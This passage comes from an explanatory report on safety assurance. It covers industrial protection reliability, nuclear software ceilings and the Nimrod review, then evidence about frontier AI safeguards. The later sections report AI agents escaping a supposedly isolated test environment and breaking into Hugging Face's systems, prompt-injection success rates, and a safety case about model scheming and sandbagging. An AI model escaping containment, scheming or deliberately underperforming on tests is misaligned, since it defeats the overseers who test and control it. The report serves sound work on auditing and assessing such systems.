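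Engineers can also use numbers to find which doubts matter most, without relying on the final figure. Bloomfield and Rushby built a small Bayesian network for software tests, using invented probabilities. In their network, an incorrect program passes the tests 33% of the time, partly because the test oracle is poor. If engineers start testing only when they are confident that the specification is testable, the rate falls to 13%. They could reasonably decide from this to improve the specification first, even though neither figure should be taken as exact.

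Such a sensitivity test is reliable only if the model is sound. In the technique that gave 86.4% for a worthless hazard list, the test would suggest that engineers need not spend much time on the list. Bloomfield and Rushby avoid many of the errors that Graydon and Holloway found, but offer no controlled study showing that their approach helps assessors make better decisions. They also acknowledge that few of the practitioners surveyed were enthusiastic about numerical methods.

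### How an audit would treat the same gap

Suppose the payment manager's initials on invoices are the only evidence that she reads them. An auditor would give the rule no credit and check more payments directly. In a safety case, the author would record a deficit beside the claim that she reads them. The author would then have to find better evidence, change the rule, or explain why the deficit is acceptable.

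A safety case gives whoever has to repair the system more information than a risk rating does, because it shows which claim lacks support and what else depends on that claim. An auditor may have the same details in the working papers, but the rating doesn't include them. The auditor's default is harder to manipulate, though, because good writing doesn't improve the rating. Someone writing a safety case can accept a gap by arguing that unfavourable evidence probably doesn't exist, and may be wrong.

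Assurance 2.0 also has a default, and its effect is wider. If a necessary claim has no support, the main claim has none either, and the engineers have to stop and correct the case. An auditor who can't rely on one control can usually continue by checking the payments, but testers can't check every dose that a pump will deliver. The engineers may therefore be tempted to call the missing support a residual doubt and carry on. A reviewer with little time could start with the list of residual doubts and ask what evidence shows that each one is small.

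## How safety engineering limits credit for untested protection

The manager in the payment example checks bills every week, so a supervisor could notice within days if she stopped. An emergency valve on a fuel tank may not be needed for years, and if it seizes, nothing at the depot will look different until the tank overfills. Engineers therefore give such equipment less credit the longer it goes without a test. Regulators also limit the credit for some kinds of protection, however good the evidence looks.

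### Probability of failure on demand

A demand is an occasion when protection has to act, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that it doesn't. Suppose a fuel tank has a trip, which consists of a sensor that detects a high fuel level and a valve that then shuts off the flow. A demand arises when the ordinary filling controls fail and fuel keeps coming in. If the trip's probability of failure on demand is 0.01, one demand in 100 ends in an overflow, on average.

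The international standard IEC 61508 sorts protection into four safety integrity levels.

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

These bands apply to equipment that faces at most one demand a year, according to the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs. The standard has separate bands, in failures per hour, for equipment in frequent or continuous use.

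IEC (2010), the sixth part of the standard, includes an example technique for calculating the failure probability of hardware. For a single device, a common approximation is

average probability of failure = λ × *T* / 2,

where λ is the rate of dangerous undetected failures and *T* is the time between tests. A dangerous undetected failure is one that would stop the device from acting and that nobody would notice without a test. Engineers call such a test a proof test. The chance of a failure between two tests is about λ × *T*. Since the failure is as likely to happen late in the interval as early, the device stays broken for half the interval on average, which explains the division by two.

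Suppose the trip has two such failures per million hours, or one every 57 years. A year has 8,760 hours, so with yearly tests the average probability of failure is

0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0088,

which is in level 2. If nobody tests the trip for ten years, the approximation gives 0.088. This is slightly too high, because it ignores the fact that a device that has already failed can't fail again. The exact average is

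1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*) = 0.083.

| Time between tests | Approximate average | Exact average | Chance of failure just before the next test | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.0088 | 0.0087 | 1.7% | 2 |
| 2 years | 0.018 | 0.017 | 3.4% | 1 |
| 5 years | 0.044 | 0.043 | 8.4% | 1 |
| 10 years | 0.088 | 0.083 | 16% | 1 |
| 15 years | 0.131 | 0.121 | 23% | None |

The design is the same in every row. After ten years without a test, the trip's average chance of failure is still within level 1, but the chance that it would fail if needed that day is 16%, which is too high for level 1. At this failure rate, testing every 14 months instead of every 12 raises the average to just above 0.01, which drops the trip from level 2 to level 1.

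### What the design allows and what the tests support

A product certificate may describe a valve as capable of level 3, but that refers to the valve's design, and a depot that buys it doesn't automatically have level 3 protection. ABB, which makes industrial control equipment, says engineers have to verify three things for each protective function: the architecture, such as whether a second valve can take over; the target failure probability; and the systematic capability, or how well the devices and the design method guard against built-in mistakes. A depot that has a level 3 valve but hasn't tested it for ten years has level 1 protection at best, because it doesn't meet the target failure probability. More frequent tests can't raise the level of a badly designed valve.

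The failure rate also needs evidence. Manufacturers may measure it in an idealised environment, and the Health and Safety Executive's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) warns that performance on site may be considerably worse. UK industry, trade unions and regulators wrote this guidance together after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot. It says that data from the actual operation or a similar one are preferable. If dirt in the fuel raised the rate from two to ten failures per million hours, a trip tested yearly would have an average probability of about 0.04 of failing when needed, which would put it in level 1.

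One trip's own record is too short to establish its failure rate. By the same reasoning as for clean samples of payments, engineers would need about 1.5 million hours without a failure, or 171 years for one trip, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than two failures per million hours. They therefore combine the records of many similar devices, which works only if those devices do the same job under similar conditions.

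Finally, the test has to be able to find the failure. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors to treat a failure that doesn't reveal itself as present until the next test that would reveal it. Suppose the depot's staff send the sensor a false signal every year and watch the alarm light come on, but never let the valve close. If this test can reveal 90% of dangerous failures and the other 10% wait ten years for a full test, the average is

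(0.9 × 0.0088) + (0.1 × 0.088) = 0.017.

The depot has a complete file of yearly tests, but its trip is still only in level 1. Under ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), inspectors also reject any claim that automatic fault detection finds 100% of faults in a complex system.

### Effective, independent and auditable

Most plants have several protections against the same accident. Layer-of-protection analysis is a simplified way to estimate how much these protections together reduce the risk. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001) traces the method to disputes over how many protections a plant needed, which the loudest or most persistent person sometimes won.

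An analyst estimates the frequency of an accident by multiplying the frequency of an initial fault, such as a stuck fuel gauge, by the failure probability of each protective layer that would have to fail for the accident to happen. Each added layer lowers the estimate, which tempts analysts to list as many as possible. Under the Health and Safety Executive guidance, an analyst may credit a layer only if it meets all three of these conditions.

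To be effective, a protection layer has to detect the danger, determine what to do, and do it in time. A high-level alarm is not a layer on its own, because somebody has to hear it and have a way to stop the fuel flow.

A protection layer must be independent of the initial fault and of the other layers. If the fuel gauge sticks, an alarm that relies on that gauge will not sound. In a more detailed analysis, engineers may accept "sufficient" independence instead, but they have to examine how each part could fail.

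It must be auditable, which means that the site can keep checking that it still works. The guidance has four questions for this:

- How could the layer's performance get worse?
- What do staff have to check to find out whether it has?
- How often do they have to check?
- How can the site confirm that the checks take place and are rigorous enough?

Sites must also keep the records. If a layer depends on people, the site needs an equivalent of a proof test, such as an emergency exercise. An operator's rounds of the tanks may earn some credit if they follow a written schedule, the operator has enough time for them and someone verifies them, but walking past the tanks now and then earns none.

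To illustrate the effect with invented figures, suppose the gauge sticks once in ten years, an operator who hears an alarm fails to stop the fuel one time in ten, and the trip is tested every year.

| What the analyst finds | Layers that earn credit | Expected overflows |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers meet the conditions | Alarm and trip | One in 11,400 years |
| The alarm uses the stuck gauge | Trip | One in 1,140 years |
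| In addition, nobody has tested the trip | None | One in 10 years |

Refusing credit in the last row is reasonable until somebody tests the trip, even though the formula for ten years without a test still gives a failure probability of 0.083, which would mean one overflow in about 120 years. The formula relies on two assumptions that an analyst can't check without test records. The first is that the trip worked on its first day. If there is a 5% chance that the installer left it disconnected, the average probability of failure rises to about 0.13, which is too high for level 1. The second is that the failure rate stays constant, while an old valve may corrode. The depot could easily restore most of the credit with a single realistic test.

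Credit is also limited for protection that works but isn't properly engineered. If an automatic trip doesn't comply with BS EN 61511, the process industry's standard for such systems, the Health and Safety Executive guidance allows it to reduce the estimated risk by a factor of ten at most, and someone still has to assess whether that much credit is justified. The same maximum applies to an alarm that runs through the ordinary control system.

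Hidden failures also limit the credit an analyst can take for time when equipment is idle. Suppose the depot fills a tank for only a tenth of the year. The AIChE, the professional body of US chemical engineers, accepts counting just a tenth of the shut-off valve's failures only if the site reliably finds and repairs hidden ones before filling starts. Otherwise, a valve that sticks open in an idle month will still be stuck when the tank is filled.

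### Ceilings on claims for software

The formula for proof tests is of little use for software, because a design fault is present from the first day. A yearly test will pass every time if its inputs don't trigger the fault.

Nuclear regulators have responded by capping the reliability that an operator can claim. ONR considers a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 the best that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques. Without a robust justification, the claim should generally be no better than about 0.3, or three failures in every ten demands. Better claims depend on the system's importance and on how its makers built and checked it.

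| Class of system | Techniques ONR initially expects | Claim it initially accepts | Best claim with enough support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most important) | Level 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | Level 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | Level 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

In the first row, the operator has to apply the techniques for level 4, which runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, but gets credit only for 1 in 10,000, the least reliable end of that range.

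Eleven regulators and technical organisations from nine countries take a similar position in the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026). They call for "extreme caution" with any claim that a single system's probability of failure is below 1 in 10,000. They think their positions also apply to newer technology in nuclear plants, including machine learning.

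Credit for untested protection is capped partly because high reliability takes so many tests to demonstrate. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects about 46,000 tests without a failure to show, with 99% confidence, that the probability of failure is no more than 1 in 10,000 each time the protection is needed.

Copies of a program share its faults. If a valve fails at random, a second valve will probably still work, but two computers running the same program on the same readings will probably fail together. Using different programs helps, but engineers can't yet demonstrate that two complex programs fail independently. Suppose two systems each fail once in 10,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail once in 100 million demands. If 1% of one system's failures also affect the other, both fail about once in a million.

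Operators may not combine several weak reliability claims into a strong one. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software forbids them to replace one system that fails on 1 demand in 10,000 with four that each fail on 1 in 10, although multiplying the four probabilities gives the same figure. If a condition that defeats all four systems is present on 1 demand in 100, the four will fail together on at least 1 demand in 100.

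A ceiling also allows for mistakes in the argument itself. Suppose engineers calculate a failure probability of one in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their reasoning is wrong and the system really fails one time in ten. That possibility alone contributes

0.001 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000,

a hundred times the calculated figure. More decimal places in the calculation would make no difference.

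If a plant needs more protection than the ceiling allows, it has to add a different kind of protection. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England needed a combined failure probability of 1 in 10 million. The justification typically combined 1 in 1,000 for the primary protection system with 1 in 10,000 for the secondary one, and relied on the secondary system being simple hardware. ONR still expects a simple hardware system in such cases.

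### Whether a ceiling ignores good evidence

A fixed ceiling gives the same credit to a program whose evidence barely supports a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 and to one with much better evidence. That may discourage operators from collecting more evidence. The ceiling also seems hard to reconcile with aviation's safety record. Rushby (2015) noted in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that no serious aircraft incident had been traced to software that failed to meet its requirements, although some had been traced to faulty requirements. The guidelines for the most critical aircraft software contain 71 objectives, and their record suggests that careful development can produce very reliable programs.

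An aircraft program runs on every flight, while a reactor's protection system may go years without being needed. If 100 plants each had one demand a year on their protection systems, they would need 460 years to collect 46,000 demands. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software accepts experience from other installations only if the functions and inputs can be shown to have been the same, and operators must give evidence that the records omit no significant faults. Even then, the experience counts as a form of testing, not as proof of good design. Rushby acknowledged that the historical record becomes less relevant when new kinds of systems are introduced.

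The ceiling is somewhat flexible. ONR accepts that better techniques could one day justify a lower figure. It may also allow a best estimate below 1 in 10,000 in a model of the whole plant's risk, but not in the assessment of the system itself. Research for ONR reviewed 52 documents from the nuclear and other high-risk industries to suggest improvements to its guidance on this subject.

The objection is strongest for a simple program with a long record in identical installations. For new or complex software, the ceiling seems a sensible default, because the evidence for a better figure would depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can test. Adding a second system of a different kind costs more than strengthening the argument for the first, but the second system can still provide protection if that argument is wrong.

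### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched an exposed hot pipe, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The aircraft had a safety case. According to *The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry into the loss (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew it up, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

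The Nimrod safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. But the Haddon-Cave review called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. The review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, states that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". If these groups did not overlap, only 30% of the hazards had been both classified and fully assessed.

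The safety case was nevertheless presented and accepted as support for keeping the aircraft in service. In a speech published as Judiciary UK's *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave described a large amount of paper that said the aircraft was safe when it manifestly was not. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which led those involved to treat the safety case as paperwork. The ministry was also going through reorganisation and funding cuts.

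Thirty years of flying is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if the fleet had never had a fire of this kind, that record would show with 95% confidence only that such fires happen less than about once in ten years. The calculation also assumes that the aircraft and their use stay the same, but fuel seals age. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* relates a similar point from the review, that the space shuttle Challenger and the Piper Alpha oil platform could both have passed as safe on their past incidents alone the day before they were lost.

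A reviewer could have found the main problem by counting the hazards in each category, without knowing anything about aircraft. Because 70% of the hazards were open or unclassified, the main claim had no support, however well the engineers had handled the rest. The reviewer could then have asked what evidence the engineers had used to close some of the other hazards, which might have exposed the errors that the review found throughout the work.

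It would have taken an engineer to find the fatal hazard, most directly by following the fuel pipes through the aircraft, looking for places where a leak could reach something hot, and comparing those places with the list of hazards. For each place, the engineer would ask what prevented a leak from igniting and when somebody last tested that protection. The independent adviser's signature could have added confidence only if the adviser had made checks like these, or at least confirmed that somebody else had. Haddon-Cave found a "yawning gap between the appearance and reality of safety" and made 84 recommendations, almost all of which the government accepted.

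## What evidence exists that AI safeguards work

Assessors of advanced AI systems work mostly from documents that the developers wrote. Few outsiders can inspect an AI company's models, computers and records the way an engineer could have traced the fuel pipes through the Nimrod aircraft. In late 2026, assessors have five main kinds of material.

| Material | Who produces it | What an assessor can learn |
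|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Developer | Which dangerous abilities the company says it will test for, and which safeguards it plans |
| System card or model card | Developer | How one model did in the company's tests |
| Risk report or safety case | Developer | Why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable |
| Government tests | Bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute | How a model or safeguard did when somebody else tested it |
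| Outside review | Researchers and evaluation organisations | Whether the developer's argument stands up to what the reviewers could see |

A developer's safety framework describes how its safeguards are designed. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks, more than twice as many as at the start of 2025. A system card can include evidence of how the safeguards operate, but the developer chose the tests, ran them and decided what to publish.

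General certificates don't show that AI safeguards work. SOC 2 has no criteria specific to AI, so a clean report may show that a developer controls access to its servers but not that its model refuses dangerous requests. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI systems, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), its auditors check whether management processes exist, not whether the staff understand the systems.

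A well-written safety case may be weaker evidence than it used to be of what its writers know. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that developers work under time pressure and increasingly use AI to write such documents. A safety case could therefore be coherent without anyone having thought the problem through. The researchers suggest that the person who approves a system should have to explain its safety argument, make predictions from it and say what they don't understand. They have devised tests for this but have not yet tried them.

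### Training models to resist attacks

Developers train their models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to bypass its safeguards, and they report how often such attacks succeed. Bengio and colleagues found that the reported success rate had fallen slightly over time, but that attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

How good that sounds depends on the number of tries. If every try had the same independent chance of success, *p*, then

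1 − (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.5,

which gives a *p* of about 6.7%. A company could then truthfully say that its model blocks 93% of attacks, although an attacker with 50 tries would succeed 97% of the time. Real tries are not independent. Attackers learn from their failures, which helps them, but some targets may resist every attack they know. An assessor therefore needs results for different numbers of tries, from attackers as skilled as the ones the company expects.

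Outsiders have confirmed that the safeguard can fail. In one study that invited the public to attack models, participants made more than 60,000 successful prompt injections. But we can't calculate a failure rate from that count without the number of attempts. The study was also not wholly independent, because Bengio and colleagues mark it as coming from an AI company or from a team in which at least half the members work for one.

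Developers sometimes treat an inconclusive test result as a reason for caution, much as auditors do. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added stronger safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. This was a sensible response to weak evidence about the models, but the companies still needed separate evidence that the safeguards worked.

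### The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind published a safety case for a different kind of claim, that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model is unable to cause severe harm by scheming. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. The argument has two parts:

- To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and also have basic situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances.
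- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

For the second part, DeepMind tested the model on proxy tasks, which stand in for what a scheming model would have to do.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) asked whether the tasks in the safety case measured the right abilities, whether the model clearly did badly on them, and whether the results would carry over to real use. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on the case, using the Assurance 2.0 method. They had limited contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft.

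Auditors found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the strong claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. They reached the same findings for situational awareness. The strong claims had less support partly because the model might have more tools or information in real use than in the tests, and partly because DeepMind gave no proof against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

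The reviewers weighed the results as Assurance 2.0 suggests, but answered in words because any figures would have been highly subjective. The two people who did this work found the exercise valuable but its outputs "not directly useful".

The reviewers also challenged the first part of DeepMind's argument, which was that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. In reply, the reviewers cited two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

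The Knight Capital loss falls below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers set for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike case alone shows that one bad change can get past ordinary controls and do severe damage without any stealth. Because the CrowdStrike failure was an accident, it does not show how easily someone could do the same on purpose.

The reviewers did not know which Google employees would use the model, with what tools, or under what oversight. They had no access to any underlying hazard analysis. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case when deciding to release the model or had written it only as research.

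If DeepMind's work was only research, the reviewers judged it by a stricter standard than it was meant to meet. They credited DeepMind with publishing an unusually clear argument and its tests, which made their review possible, and said that the gaps reflected the state of the field. Their review leaves the strong claim undecided and does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro can scheme successfully.

### A test environment that was not isolated

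Developers often test what AI agents can do in a closed environment so that the agents' actions don't affect anyone else. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment, which the testers had assumed was isolated, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Isolation is a control, and its operation is unverified until somebody has tried to get out. Earlier tests without an escape are weak evidence, because the agents may not have looked for a way out or may have lacked the skill to use one. It is the same problem as with an emergency valve that nobody has tested. A single check at the start is also not enough if engineers keep changing the environment. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of opening a route to the outside. After 50 changes, the chance that at least one has done so is

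1 − 0.99^50 = 39%.

Before each test, the developer could run a harmless program inside the environment that tries to reach an outside computer. This would catch routes that the engineers thought of, but a capable agent might find others, so a separate system that watches for outgoing traffic would be useful even if the program never got out.

Outsiders learned only part of what happened. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers carried out the only external investigation, in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

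Those three researchers worked inside the company but had at most 18 working days between them. The Gemini reviewers spent about four person-months, but mostly had to rely on what DeepMind had published. Neither group had both the time and the access that a financial auditor would expect.

### Scoring the developers' frameworks

To compare companies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) scored 12 frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best of the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54%.

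The study gives separate scores for the description of a safeguard, the evidence that it is sufficient, and checks by outsiders. The table shows the best scores for two types of measure.

| What the study scored | Security against theft of the model | Safeguards against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria for this type of measure | 74% (Amazon) | 40% (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) |
| Evidence that the measures are sufficient | 50% (Amazon) | 25% (six companies) |
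| Verification by outsiders | 25% (Anthropic and OpenAI) | 25% (OpenAI and G42) |

Amazon scored 74% in large part because it described its security in detail, over almost three pages. It scored 50% for evidence because it used formal methods, a type of mathematical proof, to verify some of the measures. A customer who saw only the 74% might think Amazon had provided more evidence than it had.

The companies also rarely say what result would count as success. None scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, such as fewer than 1% of bypass attempts succeeding. Without such a target, a company can describe almost any test result as satisfactory.

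Stelling and colleagues assessed what the companies wrote, not what they did. A company could do thorough tests without mentioning them in its framework, or break its promises. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed to sharing test results. A score of 0% means that the framework doesn't mention something, so an assessor can't know from the score whether the company neglects it or only leaves it out of the document. A high score doesn't show good quality either, because a company that commits to clear danger thresholds can score well even if it sets them too high.

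The scores also call for caution for two smaller reasons. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework they had assessed, so its score may be out of date.

Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations in a voluntary AI reporting scheme. Few of them disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls corresponded to real-world outcomes. Other research found that even leading companies often had no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents. After an escape from a test environment, for example, such a system would identify the document that described the environment as isolated, the evidence for that claim, and any other environments that relied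 on the same evidence.

### How confident a safety case can make anyone

Small doubts about separate claims add up in an AI safety case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify this for the claim that a system poses no unacceptable risk of helping cyberattackers. They took a small part of the argument with seven components, all of which must be true. To reach 95% confidence in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, whether they added the doubts or multiplied the probabilities.

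Barrett and colleagues thought it would be very hard to reach 99.3% for claims about the future, such as what attackers will be able to do with a model, and harder still for a full safety case. However, an argument can be stronger if several different kinds of evidence support the same claim. A developer can also make a weaker claim that is easier to support, for example that the chance of harm above a certain amount is below a stated limit.

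Two experts may give very different probabilities for the same component. In the Delphi method, experts make separate estimates and revise them after seeing one another's reasons. Barrett and colleagues proposed a version in which language models replace the experts. Others can repeat the process and read the reasoning, but the estimate can still be wrong. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistake, so their agreement would add little evidence that the estimate is right.

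They knew of no standard guidelines for assessing confidence in AI safety cases, so two companies could both claim 95% confidence and mean quite different things.

### A critique from safety engineering

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. In established industries, engineers begin a safety case early in development and keep it up to date until the system goes out of service. Many AI safety cases focus on the decision to release a finished model, so their argument amounts to saying that the developers looked for dangerous behaviour and found none.

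Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation. Engineers test aircraft engines, for instance by simulating bird strikes, but an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions throughout its design, not because the test aircraft didn't crash. For a model that might help someone make a weapon, a fuller case would cover what the developers removed from the training data, how they trained the model to refuse, what filters they added and how they watch for misuse after release. The developers would also record the risk that remained at each stage and who accepted it.

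They also found a missing step in the cyber argument that Barrett and colleagues used. The argument presents evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but doesn't explain why the evidence supports that claim. A reader can't tell which attacks the tests covered or why the others don't matter.

The researchers they criticise can reply that they deliberately limited their framework to release decisions and said others could adapt it to training. The comparison to aircraft is also imperfect, because aviation engineers have decades of experience with which design practices prevent failures and AI developers do not. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for an aircraft until somebody shows which decisions prevent failures. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that many of the numerical methods in safety engineering may not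 work well for advanced AI.

Their criticism is still useful to an assessor, because records from development may help explain a test result. If a model fails to give instructions for making a weapon, it may lack the information, or it may have the information and refuse to give it. In the second case, someone who bypasses the refusal could still get the instructions. Records of the training data can help the assessor tell which is true.

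### Proposed levels of assurance

A report that a model passed an audit means little unless readers know how thorough the audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels to indicate this.

| Level | Typical time and access | What auditors could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; use of the model through its ordinary interface, plus some internal information | Find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious failures of safeguards |
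| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the inside of the model, internal records and staff in several departments | Repeat some of the company's tests, and find careless work and selective reporting |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine any concern | Follow major decisions as they happen and look for hidden training |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Look for active deception, including tampering with hardware |

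At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They can't detect intentional concealment, or gaps between the company's documents and its practice. At level 2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, and check that the model they tested is the one customers use. Audits at lower levels can reveal mistakes but are less likely to reveal fraud.

The levels describe the strength of the evidence, not the quality of the safeguards, so an auditor could in principle be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor. This avoids the ambiguity of scales on which a low grade could mean either a failed control or an untested one.

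Higher levels also cover more of the company. Suppose a company protects its public service well but stores the model on poorly secured computers. An auditor who tests only the service might rate it well, but a thief could copy the model and run it without the safeguards. Conclusions go out of date as models and filters change, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds and withdraw it when those conditions no longer apply.

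They described level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a baseline, with level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become possible by the middle of that year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027, but only if companies and others soon invested heavily in the necessary tools. Several authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and could gain business from such audits. That is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, though those organisations are also well placed to know what auditors can do.

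*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes ratings that treat missing evidence differently. The lowest of its four ratings means that the auditor had inadequate access, and if any stage of a system's development gets this rating, so does the whole system. This prevents a company from passing by refusing access, but it may also hide a known failure. For example, if auditors find that a company's filters don't meet the basic standard (the second-lowest rating) and the company then refuses to show them its training records, the overall rating falls to "inadequate access". Readers may then never learn about the filters unless the ratings for each stage are also published.

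*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades audits of AI agents by other AI agents on three things: who appointed the auditor, whether it runs on the same model as the system it audits, and where the evidence comes from. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. For example, an auditor appointed by a regulator earns a 3 for appointment, but if it uses the company's own model and the company's self-reported logs, it earns a 0 on the other two and a 0 overall. Averaging the grades would give it a 1, crediting it with independence it doesn't have in practice.

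*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026) includes an audit record for AI that runs on phones and computers, with separate entries for a control's maturity, the strength of the evidence, the test result and the status of the claim. An auditor could record that a control is mature but has weak evidence and no test result, which a single grade would obscure.

Most such schemes remain unproven in practice. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on audits of systems that combine AI with other components, found that more than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. Fewer than 5% of the studies referred to an established standard or certification, and most of the audits had no external, independent auditor.

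### How much access auditors need

Developers are reluctant to let auditors see inside their models because they want to protect trade secrets and private data. Goyal and colleagues therefore tested how much that access matters. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model's internal calculations each auditor could see, how many questions it could ask, and how large the auditor was.

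| The auditor's task | What helped most |
|---|---|
| Measure how differently a model treats two groups of people | More questions and a larger auditor |
| Detect whether the developer has substituted the model's answer to a different question | Access to internal calculations |
| Detect lies by a large language model | Access to one layer of internal calculations, with modest gains from more questions and a larger auditor |

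The second task is to test whether the answers are authentic, like checking whether an employee has edited a bank statement. The developer may be able to offer more questions in place of deeper access if the auditor trusts the answers, but this is a poor substitute if the auditor suspects that the developer has altered them.

These results are only a first guide. For the first two tasks, the researchers used small models they had built themselves, and a better audit method might achieve more with the same access. In the third task, more access did not always help with kinds of lies that were absent from the auditor's training.

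### What the law asks for

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines may reward vague commitments, since a company that says it "may consider" more safeguards can hardly be found in violation, unlike one that promises to keep successful attacks below 1%.

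The same law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but defines them narrowly. According to Goyal and colleagues, the definition covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face breach began in an evaluation and did not trigger mandatory reporting. A developer may not have to tell the state about an escape from a test environment, even though it is strong evidence that a control has failed.

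In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for risk management. Neither this code nor SB 53 is an auditing standard like AS 2201, which specifies what auditors must test and when a weakness requires an adverse opinion.

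By late November 2026, some proposed US federal laws would have required audits of advanced AI developers. People in the field were also discussing embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and many outside auditors who are more independent but see less.

In either case, somebody would have to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Its inspectors, unlike customers, could read the working papers behind an AI audit and find out whether the auditors had tested a safeguard or only read the developer's description of it.

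## Applying the rules to an AI safeguard

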